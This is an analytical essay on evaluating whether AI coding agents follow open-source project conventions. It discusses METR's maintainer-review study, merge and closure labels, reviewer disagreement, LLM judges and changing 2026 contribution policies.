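Averaged over the five models, the share of patches that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. METR then divided the acceptance rates by 0.68, treating the rejected human patches as a measure of noise, which narrowed the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that about 58 per cent of the agents' attempts passed the tests and about 23 per cent also satisfied a maintainer. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39 per cent of the passing patches, which is 58 per cent of the rate for human patches.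 METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one bad patch in ten, the share of good patches among those that passed would be (0.39 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 50 per cent instead of 58. The baseline is also uncertain, because 32 acceptances out of 47 are consistent with a true rate of about 54 to 80 per cent.

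When maintainers requested changes, their main reason was that the patch did not properly resolve the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality. The quality category includes wordy code, bad style, and failure to follow the repository's standards, so the study does not give a separate share for failure to follow those standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that many rejections were for basic functional errors.

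The size of the quality category would not show how often agents broke conventions. A maintainer who found a bug would give it as the main reason for rejection, even if the work also broke conventions. METR also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones, and the private copies of the projects could not run their automated style checks. If Jinja had been in the study, its rules on new tests and on formatting with Black would have had little effect on the results.

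As models improved, their patches failed for different reasons. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 produced fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose main flaw was poor quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. It stresses that they had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The human patches in the baseline were final versions that maintainers had already approved, which could matter a good deal. In *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?*, Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio (2021) compared 27,736 patches to OpenStack, a cloud-computing project, before and after review. The reviewed versions tended to be closer to the coding patterns of accepted patches.

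Human first drafts would be a fairer baseline for agents. Letting the agents revise would also make the comparison more equal, but if the feedback stated the convention, the test would no longer measure whether they could infer it.

METR lists other limitations. The issues were old, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, and all the agents used the same harness. Current maintainers were judging old code, so some of the human patches they rejected may have met the standards of their time.

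The adjusted gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest may have stricter standards, or its one participating maintainer may be a stricter reviewer. These explanations cannot be separated, because Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, and the two from scikit-learn reviewed different patches.

### Merges and closures as labels

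Recruiting maintainers takes time and money, while GitHub already records the outcomes of very many pull requests. A tester could count a pull request as accepted if it was merged and rejected if it was closed without merging.

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 agent pull requests, dated May to July 2025, that 2,361 repositories had merged or closed. The paper reports that in 78.9 per cent of them, a single person both reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it, though its count of 19,488 is 77.1 per cent of the total. In another 9.8 per cent, one person reviewed the work and only the agent committed code.

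*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the pull request's author was the only human reviewer for 40.1 per cent of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5 per cent of human ones. When an agent's pull request is merged this way, the decision is made by one person, who may also have set the agent to work, so the merge is weak evidence of what the rest of the project would accept.

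The merged code may also differ from what the agent wrote. If a maintainer fixes the agent's naming and adds a changelog entry before merging, the record shows a success even though the agent broke two conventions. A tester should assess the agent's last version before any person edited it. The maintainer's edits are probably better evidence about the conventions than the merge.

Raida told Help Net Security (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*) that projects merged 81.2 per cent of the pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3 per cent of those that involved several people. New features were the most common type of pull request in the first group and fixes in the second, so the similar merge rates do not show that a second reviewer makes no difference.

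It is unclear how many agent pull requests people review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4 per cent have no record of human review, which is hard to reconcile with Raida's figures. Raida has no category for pull requests without a reviewer, so the study may count whoever merged or closed one as its reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) warns that a missing record doesn't prove there was no review, because people may review silently.

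Merge rates also reflect how strict a repository is. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined ag	pull requests intended to make programs faster. Repositories merged 57 per cent of these overall, but those that merged at most 40 per cent of their other agent pull requests merged only 27 per cent. An agent tested mainly in permissive projects would appear to understand conventions better than one tested in strict projects.

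Closures are just as hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examines 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI-generated work. The researchers searched titles and labels in 10,000 popular repositories for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam", and found marked pull requests in 76 repositories. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786. Half of the pull requests closed without merging were closed within about six hours.

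According to the abstract, maintainers gave no reason for most of these decisions, but the paper's table lists only 439 unexplained cases, about 25 per cent of the 1,779 pull requests still available to read. The true share may be higher, because some pull requests seem to have no entry in the table. The entries add up to only 1,760, even though one pull request can have several.

Two repositories also supplied 42 per cent of the pull requests and 339 of the 439 unexplained cases. They are Hugging Face's Transformers and Click, a command-line library from the group that maintains Jinja. In the other repositories, only about 10 per cent of pull requests were unexplained.

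The next table regroups the 1,161 reasons that maintainers did give.

| What the reason concerned | Reasons | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, quality or value of the change | 454 | 39 |
| The project's AI policy or contribution guidelines | 229 | 20 |
| Signs of AI authorship, or opposition to AI | 133 | 11 |
| Duplicate work, or an issue already fixed or assigned | 121 | 10 |
| The contributor's profile, silence or motives | 115 | 10 |
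| Failed builds or missing evidence of testing | 109 | 9 |

The policy and guideline violations are the clearest evidence about conventions, although a demand for proof of testing can be a convention too. A model trained to predict all of these closures might do well by associating new accounts with closure, which would not help an agent write an acceptable patch.

A closure can also be a correct label for one purpose but not for another. The Godot game engine's maintainers rejected a small bug fix from the developer Miguel de Icaza that his team had already tested in production. De Icaza (2026) writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that the fix violated their AI policy because he had disclosed using AI. The closure is good evidence that the contribution broke one of Godot's conventions, but poor evidence about the quality of the code.

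*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests that outcomes alone are not enough to assess an agent's performance. The discussion around a decision can help, but often there is none. Farrag cites a comparison of closed agent and human pull requests in which the median pull request in each group had no inline review comments.

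### How far insiders agree

Disagreement between insiders limits how well any judge can predict their verdicts. Suppose a project has many maintainers and a tester collects 100 patches. The maintainers would all agree on 60 patches. On each of the other 40, three quarters of them would give one verdict and a quarter the other. The tester asks one randomly chosen maintainer about each patch and uses her answer as the correct label.

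Suppose each of 100 patches is labelled by one maintainer, and that maintainers all agree on 60 of the patches but split 75% to 25% on each of the other 40. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be expected to match 90 of the labels (60 + 40 × 0.75), which is the limit without access to the labels or knowledge of who gave them. A second maintainer would match only 85 (60 + 40 × (0.75² + 0.25²)). A model that matched 87 would therefore predict maintainers' verdicts better than a maintainer does, despite its 13 apparent mistakes. If it matched 97, the tester should suspect that it had access to the labels or had learned one reviewer's quirks. Using the majority verdict of three maintainers as the label for each patch would raise the limit from 90 to about 94.

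In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), language models agreed with human labels of code commits at a kappa of about 0.7. The paper argues that this is close to the maximum for such noisy labels, and that higher agreement could not be told apart from the models copying the main labeller's errors.

The limit is different for an agent that writes patches, because it can avoid borderline choices and submit work that every maintainer would accept. Its acceptance rate in this example could therefore reach 100 per cent. Similarly, a very good agent could exceed METR's 68 per cent, which is a comparison with past human work.

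Developers who judge patches separately may agree much less than the maintainers in the example. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers, all at Google, assessed 52 patches for five bugs. Each patch had passed the test that exposed its bug. Each rater first listed the requirements for a valid fix, then judged the patches against that list. Their agreement was low (Fleiss's kappa of 0.31). They disagreed about the cause of the bug, and also about two matters that conventions often govern, unnecessary changes and requirements unrelated to function.

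The raters then worked out a template for such lists and wrote a shared list for each bug. Three new raters judged the same patches against these lists and reached a kappa of 0.66. The shared lists evidently removed much of the disagreement, but this kappa measures only agreement about whether a patch meets a list, not whether the list is right. If a project's maintainers disagree about a convention and the list includes only one version of it, the score won't reflect their disagreement. The raters also may not have been maintainers of the code, so their kappa is only a rough guide to how much insiders would agree.

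Records from real projects show how insiders judge work, although their verdicts are not independent. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) covers 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Between 15 and 37 per cent of the patch revisions examined had both positive and negative scores. When the two were equally strong, the projects still merged the patch 71 per cent of the time on average.

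Reviewers in these projects can see earlier scores, and positive scores came first in 70 per cent of the divided cases. Hirao and colleagues suggest that some reviewers feel pressure to criticise a patch that is about to be merged. Many disagreements may also have little to do with conventions. When projects abandoned patches that had divided their core developers, the reasons often included release planning or someone else's work on the same problem.

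Forum moderators overrule one another as well. *The Gray Area* examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones, and found that 13.5 per cent belonged to disputed cases, in which one moderator reversed another's decision. Many of these cases were not disagreements between insiders, because a person was restoring a comment that a bot had removed over a keyword.

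The study does not make clear how often two people disagreed. It attributes 54 per cent of the disputed actions to cases with only human moderators, but elsewhere reports that only 8 per cent of disputes both began and ended with a person. Disagreement between people could therefore affect about 7 per cent of all moderation or only about 1 per cent.

Either figure probably understates the disagreement, because a dispute appears in the log only if a second moderator reviews the decision and acts. In interviews for *Venire* (2024), a system that sends difficult cases to a panel of moderators, one moderator said that colleagues are very rarely aware of one another's decisions. Another said that the team tries to back its members' decisions even when others might disagree. To measure agreement properly, a tester would have to ask several moderators to judge the same cases separately.

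Language models do worst on some of the cases that divide people. In *The Gray Area*, Llama 70B had a macro-F1 score (F1 averaged over approvals and removals) of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 when human moderators had disagreed. Random guessing would score about 0.50. The study treated the last moderator's action as correct, so some of the model's errors may have matched the overruled moderator's decision.

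### What programs and language models miss

Executable checks avoid much of this noise. They are cheap and repeatable, so they can grade next year's models under the same conditions, whereas METR would have to recruit maintainers again. When a checker is wrong, anyone can read it and find the mistake. For example, the two engineers who reviewed SWE-CC's checkers could identify rules that the programs applied too broadly.

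However, checks can enforce only what somebody thought of in advance. In the slop study, the largest group of reasons for closing pull requests concerned the correctness, quality or value of the change. Maintainers objected that a change was pointless, solved a problem that never occurs in practice or made no sense to them. An insider can see that a patch adds a feature the project has deliberately avoided, but nobody could write a check for every unwanted feature.

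A test may also require a detail that the task description doesn't mention, such as an exact error message or output format. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses a language model to review how patches were graded, and instructs it to mark a patch correct if it fixes the issue and would fail only because of such details. When evaluating whether agents can infer conventions, this rule could discard the most important evidence, because the whole repository may follow the required format.

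Language models can apply standards that are hard to program, but they also make errors. SWE-Shield's judge disagreed with experts on about one patch in five. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of requirements for each bug and asked it to judge 115 patches. A separate model call had drafted the lists, and developers had to correct 44 of the 50 drafts. The judge's agreement with the human verdict (kappa) was 0.75 on the 70 per cent of patches where all three raters had agreed, and 0.57 on the full set. After discussion, the raters had rejected about 35 per cent of the patches that the judge accepted.

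Good results in validation may not carry over to other material. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 human-labelled attempts to combine conflicting changes to a program. The judge accepted none of the attempts people had found undesirable, although it missed about a third of the good ones. But it accepted four of the five resolutions that failed a simple automatic check of the code's structure. A judge may need to be validated again whenever the agents change, because newer agents can make mistakes that were not in the original sample.

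### Combining the judges

One way to combine these methods is to have insiders set the standard and machines apply it. *Introducing FrontierCode*, by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark built with more than 20 open-source developers. They wrote tasks from projects they maintain and defined what makes a patch mergeable there. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading uses hidden tests and a list of criteria written by the maintainer, including adherence to project conventions.

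Most of the work in this approach comes at the start. Cognition reports more than 40 hours per task, so 100 tasks would take over 4,000 hours, but the same criteria can then grade any number of models. The approach also relies on maintainers stating their conventions in advance, and they may not notice the ones they follow without thinking until a patch breaks one.

New verdicts from maintainers on a sample of patches could reveal these omissions and correct the automatic score. Suppose an automatic judge accepts 70 per cent of 1,000 patches. Maintainers then review a random 100 of the 1,000 and accept 58, while the judge accepts 72 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate in the sample is 14 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 70 minus 14, or 56 per cent.

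The correction removes the judge's average bias but adds uncertainty from the small sample, so a judge saves a lot of human reviewing only if it already agrees closely with insiders. If the 14-point difference came from 18 patches that only the judge accepted and 4 that only the maintainers accepted, the margin of error would be about 9 points. The maintainers' 100 verdicts alone would give a margin of nearly 10, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts would add very little. If the judge and the maintainers had disagreed on only 6 patches, 5 in one direction and 1 in the other, the margin would fall to between 5 and 6 points.

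At least two maintainers should review each patch separately and give every reason for objecting, however minor. The sample should mix agents' patches, first drafts by regular contributors, and some patches that work but deliberately break a known convention. The last group would show how often maintainers notice a breach.

The maintainers should also record a verdict before consulting any AI tool. De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review a contributor's patch before reading it line by line, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that an agent's approval is enough for the vast majority of changes. If maintainers and the automatic judge rely on similar models, they may agree because they share blind spots.

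## When a community's records mislead

Maintainers review patches by their current standards. Most tests rely instead on guides, merged code and past removals, which show what people wrote, did or rejected earlier. An agent can read these records correctly and still act in ways insiders would reject.

### Guides that differ from practice

Projects do not always work the way their guides describe. In *Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, Elazhary, Storey and colleagues (2019) took the 100 projects with the most contributors from a large set of projects that test changes automatically. They excluded 28 whose guides were very short or only linked to another page, and labelled each statement in the other 72 guides by topic. For the 53 projects whose activity they could download, they recorded four weeks of commits, issues, pull requests and comments, and reconstructed the paths that contributions took.

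About 68 per cent of the 53 projects described contributing as opening pull requests. Yet 52 of the 53 had commits that went straight to the main branch with no linked pull request. These direct commits made up a mean of 93 per cent of a project's commits, and a median of 99 per cent. Fourteen of the 72 guides also asked contributors to link related records, such as a pull request and the issue it fixes, but the researchers rarely saw anyone do so.

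The lack of links casts doubt on the 93 per cent figure, because the researchers matched commits to pull requests using references that developers had written. A reviewed commit without a reference would look like a direct commit. The abstract's main claim, that about 68 per cent of projects "diverge significantly" from the expected process, is also unclear. The paper sets no threshold for a significant divergence, and gives the same percentage for projects whose guides prescribe pull requests and for projects that reopen closed pull requests.

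Even if most commits did skip pull requests, a test should not reward an agent for doing the same. Only people with write access can commit directly, and a project may trust them to do so while expecting outsiders to go through review. Elazhary and colleagues treat the guides as applying to both groups but acknowledge that this isn't always true. A better test would compare the agent's contributions with those the project accepted from people in the agent's position.

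In other cases, a community's practice is more informative than its written guide. The rules of COSMIC, a desktop environment made by System76, used to allow AI-generated code if the contributor disclosed and understood it. According to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests*, a contributor said in August that the project was already rejecting most large pull requests written by language models. COSMIC later banned LLM-generated content from pull requests in all but one repository. An agent that submitted a large pull request under the written rule in August would probably have had it rejected, but it might have predicted this by reading recent decisions.

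A sentence from a guide, read alone, can also make a rule seem stricter than it is. In February 2026, the guide of Apache DataFusion, a query engine, stated that the project follows Conventional Commits, a standard under which titles begin with prefixes such as "fix:" or "docs:". Two sentences later, it said that the project encourages such titles but does not enforce them. The guide had the same wording in November. A checker based only on the first sentence would fail a pull request whose title has no prefix, which the project allows.

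A test should therefore reward whatever insiders would accept from a contributor like the agent, whether that means following the guide or recent practice. A tester who cannot tell which one insiders would prefer should mark the convention as undecided and leave it out of the score.

Zheng, Zhou and Tan (2026), in *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short*, built a tool that does some of this sorting automatically. It compares statements in a project's guide and other documents with the current repository and labels each as supported, conflicting or unverified. Across 94 projects, it labelled 1,239 passages supported, 37 conflicting and 261 unverified. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that it finds about 92 per cent of the conflicts it is designed to detect.

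Only about 2 per cent of the passages conflicted with the repository, but the tool checks just eight kinds of claim, such as whether a named file, issue label or script exists. It cannot check whether maintainers still want contributors to open an issue before they start work. Leaving out undecided conventions also removes the cases where an agent most needs to weigh evidence. A tester could keep those cases and score whether the agent tells its user that the records conflict.

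### What the records leave out

Moderators may have left a comment up because they never saw it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimates how often comments in Reddit's 97 most popular communities broke any of eight norms widely accepted on the platform. In 2016, about 6.3 per cent of comments did, and moderators removed only one in twenty of these. In 2020 and 2021, about 4.3 per cent did, and moderators removed one in ten of these.

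These rates can go into the formula used earlier for code review objections. Suppose moderators remove one violation in twenty if a norm exists, and none if it doesn't. Each violation they don't remove then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.95, so an agent would have to see 14 such violations before the odds fell by half. With a removal rate of one in ten, it would have to see 7.

Some of the comments may have stayed up because moderators tolerated them. Park and colleagues found that moderators were least likely to remove politically inflammatory comments and misogynistic or vulgar ones, and most likely to remove pornography and bigotry. Moderators of a political forum might see many inflammatory comments and decide to allow them. The removal rate alone cannot distinguish comments that moderators chose to allow from comments they missed.

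Merged code has the same problem. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) examined reviews in OpenStack and Qt for mentions of code smells, which are bad practices that may lead to bugs or make code harder to maintain. Reviewers did not often identify smells, which usually came from coding convention violations. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022) cites an earlier finding that code authors and reviewers in the Eclipse community ignored quite a few convention violations.

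Reviewers catch some violations of convention. Allamanis and colleagues found feedback on conventions in 18 per cent of the review threads they examined at Microsoft, but also found that a nontrivial number of violations still reached the committed code. Merged code is therefore probably better evidence of a community's conventions than first drafts are, but an agent that copies one merged example may be copying a violation.

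The records can also lose rejected versions. DataFusion squashes a pull request's commits into one when it merges them, so an agent that reads only the main branch sees the version that reviewers accepted and none of the earlier ones they objected to. GitHub now also lets projects archive pull requests. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, administrators can still open archived pull requests, but the default list can leave them out. If a project archives the work it rejects, an agent that relies on the default list will see mostly accepted work.

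One remedy is to have insiders judge a random sample of work that was left standing or merged, which would show how much they had missed. The company in the retro-inspection study does something similar by reviewing code again after the normal review. But the second judgment reflects today's standards, as in METR's review of old human patches. Sampling recent work reduces this problem, although the sample will contain few examples of conventions that seldom apply.

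### Conventions that changed during 2026

In 2026, many projects changed how they treat outside contributions, mostly because AI tools had led to more pull requests than maintainers could review. DataFusion's guide, for example, changed a lot within a year.

| Subject | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes | Split them into smaller pull requests where possible | Same advice |
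| Open pull requests | No limit | At most three, excluding drafts, for users without write access |
| An issue that someone else has started but not finished | Feel free to work on it as well | Help them; review any open pull request before opening another, and explain why a new one is needed |
| Work done with AI | The author should understand the core ideas and point out uncertain parts | A person must supervise the specific task; the project refuses fully autonomous agents |

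Suppose an agent has learned DataFusion's conventions from records up to February. In November, its user asks for a change of about 2,000 lines, on an issue where somebody else's pull request has stalled. The agent leaves a polite note on the issue, splits the work into five pull requests and tries to open them all, without mentioning the stalled one. This would have been acceptable under the February guide, but now GitHub will block the fourth pull request, and the maintainers may close the first three as duplicates that do not acknowledge the earlier work.

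The agent's mistake is easy to miss because the guide still advises splitting large changes, but the number of parts a contributor may have under review at once has changed. To comply, the agent would have to review the stalled pull request first, explain why it was not building on that work, and keep the remaining parts as drafts until there was room. An unsupervised agent should not submit anything.

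Other projects no longer accept pull requests from the public at all. The developers of the web browser Ladybird stopped on 5 June. Kling (2026) explains in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that a substantial patch used to be a reasonable sign of good faith because it implied substantial effort, but that AI tools have changed this. Ladybird also refuses patches sent through issues, comments, email or forks, so an agent that pasted its patch into a bug report would still break the rule. The project still welcomes bug reports, website testing and technical discussion.

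Ladybird also announced that it would close every open public pull request. A tester who uses closures as labels would count them all as rejections, even though the closures had nothing to do with the individual patches. These closures have a public explanation, unlike the unexplained ones in the study of AI slop, but a tester has to know about the announcement to interpret them correctly.

Giving recent evidence more weight helps with gradual changes but responds slowly to a sudden one. Suppose that a project has received pull requests at a steady rate for many years and merged most of them, and then begins to close them all. An agent halves the weight of each decision for every six months of its age. One week after the change, the new decisions carry a share of

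1 − 2^(−1/26) ≈ 0.026,

or about 3 per cent of the total weight, and they do not reach half until six months have passed. The agent could discount old evidence faster, but it would then forget conventions that rarely come up, such as how to retire an old feature. A single dated announcement from a maintainer should outweigh years of merged pull requests, which requires the agent to understand what the announcement changes.

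The tester should date every rule and compare it with the date of the task. If the rule is in a repository file, the file's history shows when the sentence was added. This comparison would reveal mismatches like the one in SWE-CC, which applied current documentation to old tasks. It would also have shown when COSMIC changed its written rule, but not when its maintainers began rejecting large AI-written pull requests.

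Open Source Says No, a site that tracks projects' AI policies, gives the date each entry was last verified. When the site was refreshed on 11 November, the entry for the browser engine Servo was still dated 12 October. Such a date shows that the rule was in the project's documents on that day, but not when it took effect or whether it has changed since.

Projects also changed in different ways, so a general trend can't replace evidence from the project itself. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) counted 221 projects on the same site on 20 November, of which 24 banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted them with conditions. The curl project, which develops a network tool, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January because too many were worthless, but it continued to allow pull requests. Its maintainers spend time on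 a pull request only after it has passed about 200 automatic checks. An agent that had learned only that projects were closing to outsiders would be wrong about curl.

### Expectations that leave little record

Some rules exist only in a repository's settings, so an agent will not find them by reading the repository's files. One such setting, which GitHub added in June, limits how many pull requests a user without write access can have open. Rouault (2026), in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*, told the mailing list of the mapping program MapServer that he had set the limit to three because agents were sending pull requests he was unwilling to review. SciPy, a scientific computing library, chose seven and exempted several people. Evgeni, in *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, describes the limit as mostly invisible.

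A maintainer's preferences about whose work to review are even harder to detect. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) says he plans to favour some pull requests over others in DataFusion and the other projects he helps maintain. He will favour those from people who use the software, have contributed before or have established GitHub accounts, and those that other contributors have approved. He used to prioritise newcomers because the projects needed more programmers and teaching them was an investment in the community.

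This preference may appear in the records only as a delay. An agent could not easily tell whether a pull request waited because its author does not use DataFusion or because Lamb was busy. He admits that some delays come from his habit of starting too many things at once. The old records would also mislead the agent, since they date from when he put newcomers first.

Lamb's plan may not be a convention. He published it on his personal site, and DataFusion's other maintainers may order their work differently. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, makes a similar complaint about people who have AI find and fix problems in projects they neither use nor care about. But agreement between maintainers of different projects does not show that the maintainers of one project agree, so a tester would have to ask DataFusion's other maintainers before scoring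 an agent on the plan.

A better patch would not make its author a user of the software. However, Lamb also complains that many pull requests describe the code in detail but give little context about the problem being solved. An agent can supply that context by asking its user what went wrong and putting the answer in the description. A tester could score this without penalising the agent for who sent it.

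Maintainers can also rely on signals that they never thought of as rules. *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) gives an example from the drawing tool tldraw, which Ruiz runs. He used to record bugs in very short, vague issues, which outsiders ignored because they looked unfinished. He then began using an AI command to expand his notes into full issues, some of which described bugs that did not exist. Contributors' agents assumed these were accurate and sent patches for them. The issues were genuine records from an insider's account, but nobody with standing in the project had decided that the work was worth doing.

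Such records may become more common as projects give routine work to their own agents. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports the software company Vercel's claim that its agents write 25 to 35 per cent of the pull requests it merges into its AI SDK. Another agent that copies this code may learn the habits of Vercel's agents, including ones the maintainers have never considered. Recording who wrote and who approved each artifact would help, but only where people disclose the use of AI.

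When the records don't answer a question, an agent can ask an insider. Evgeni invites anyone who reaches SciPy's limit to send a short note, and they don't have to justify another pull request. Sometimes asking is the only way to find out. The note-taking program Joplin now accepts pull requests only from long-term contributors. In the discussion of Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, someone who had contributed for a year had to ask whether they still qualified.

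But questions take up the time that maintainers are trying to protect, and some communities restrict them too. Since 29 June, GitHub has let projects allow only collaborators to open issues, which closes one of the usual places to ask. The game engine Godot bans AI-generated text in communication between people (Hackaday, *Godot’s New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop*, 2026), so an agent should leave its user to write the question. Insiders may not know the answer either. In August, a member of the steering committee for GRASS, another mapping program, suggested a limit on open pull requests, and the reply indicated that one was already in place (Choinière, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, 2026).

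A tester could let the agent ask a few questions and have several maintainers prepare answers in advance, to avoid burdening a live project. The score could include whether the agent asked about points where the records conflicted and whether it wasted questions on things the current guide already explained.
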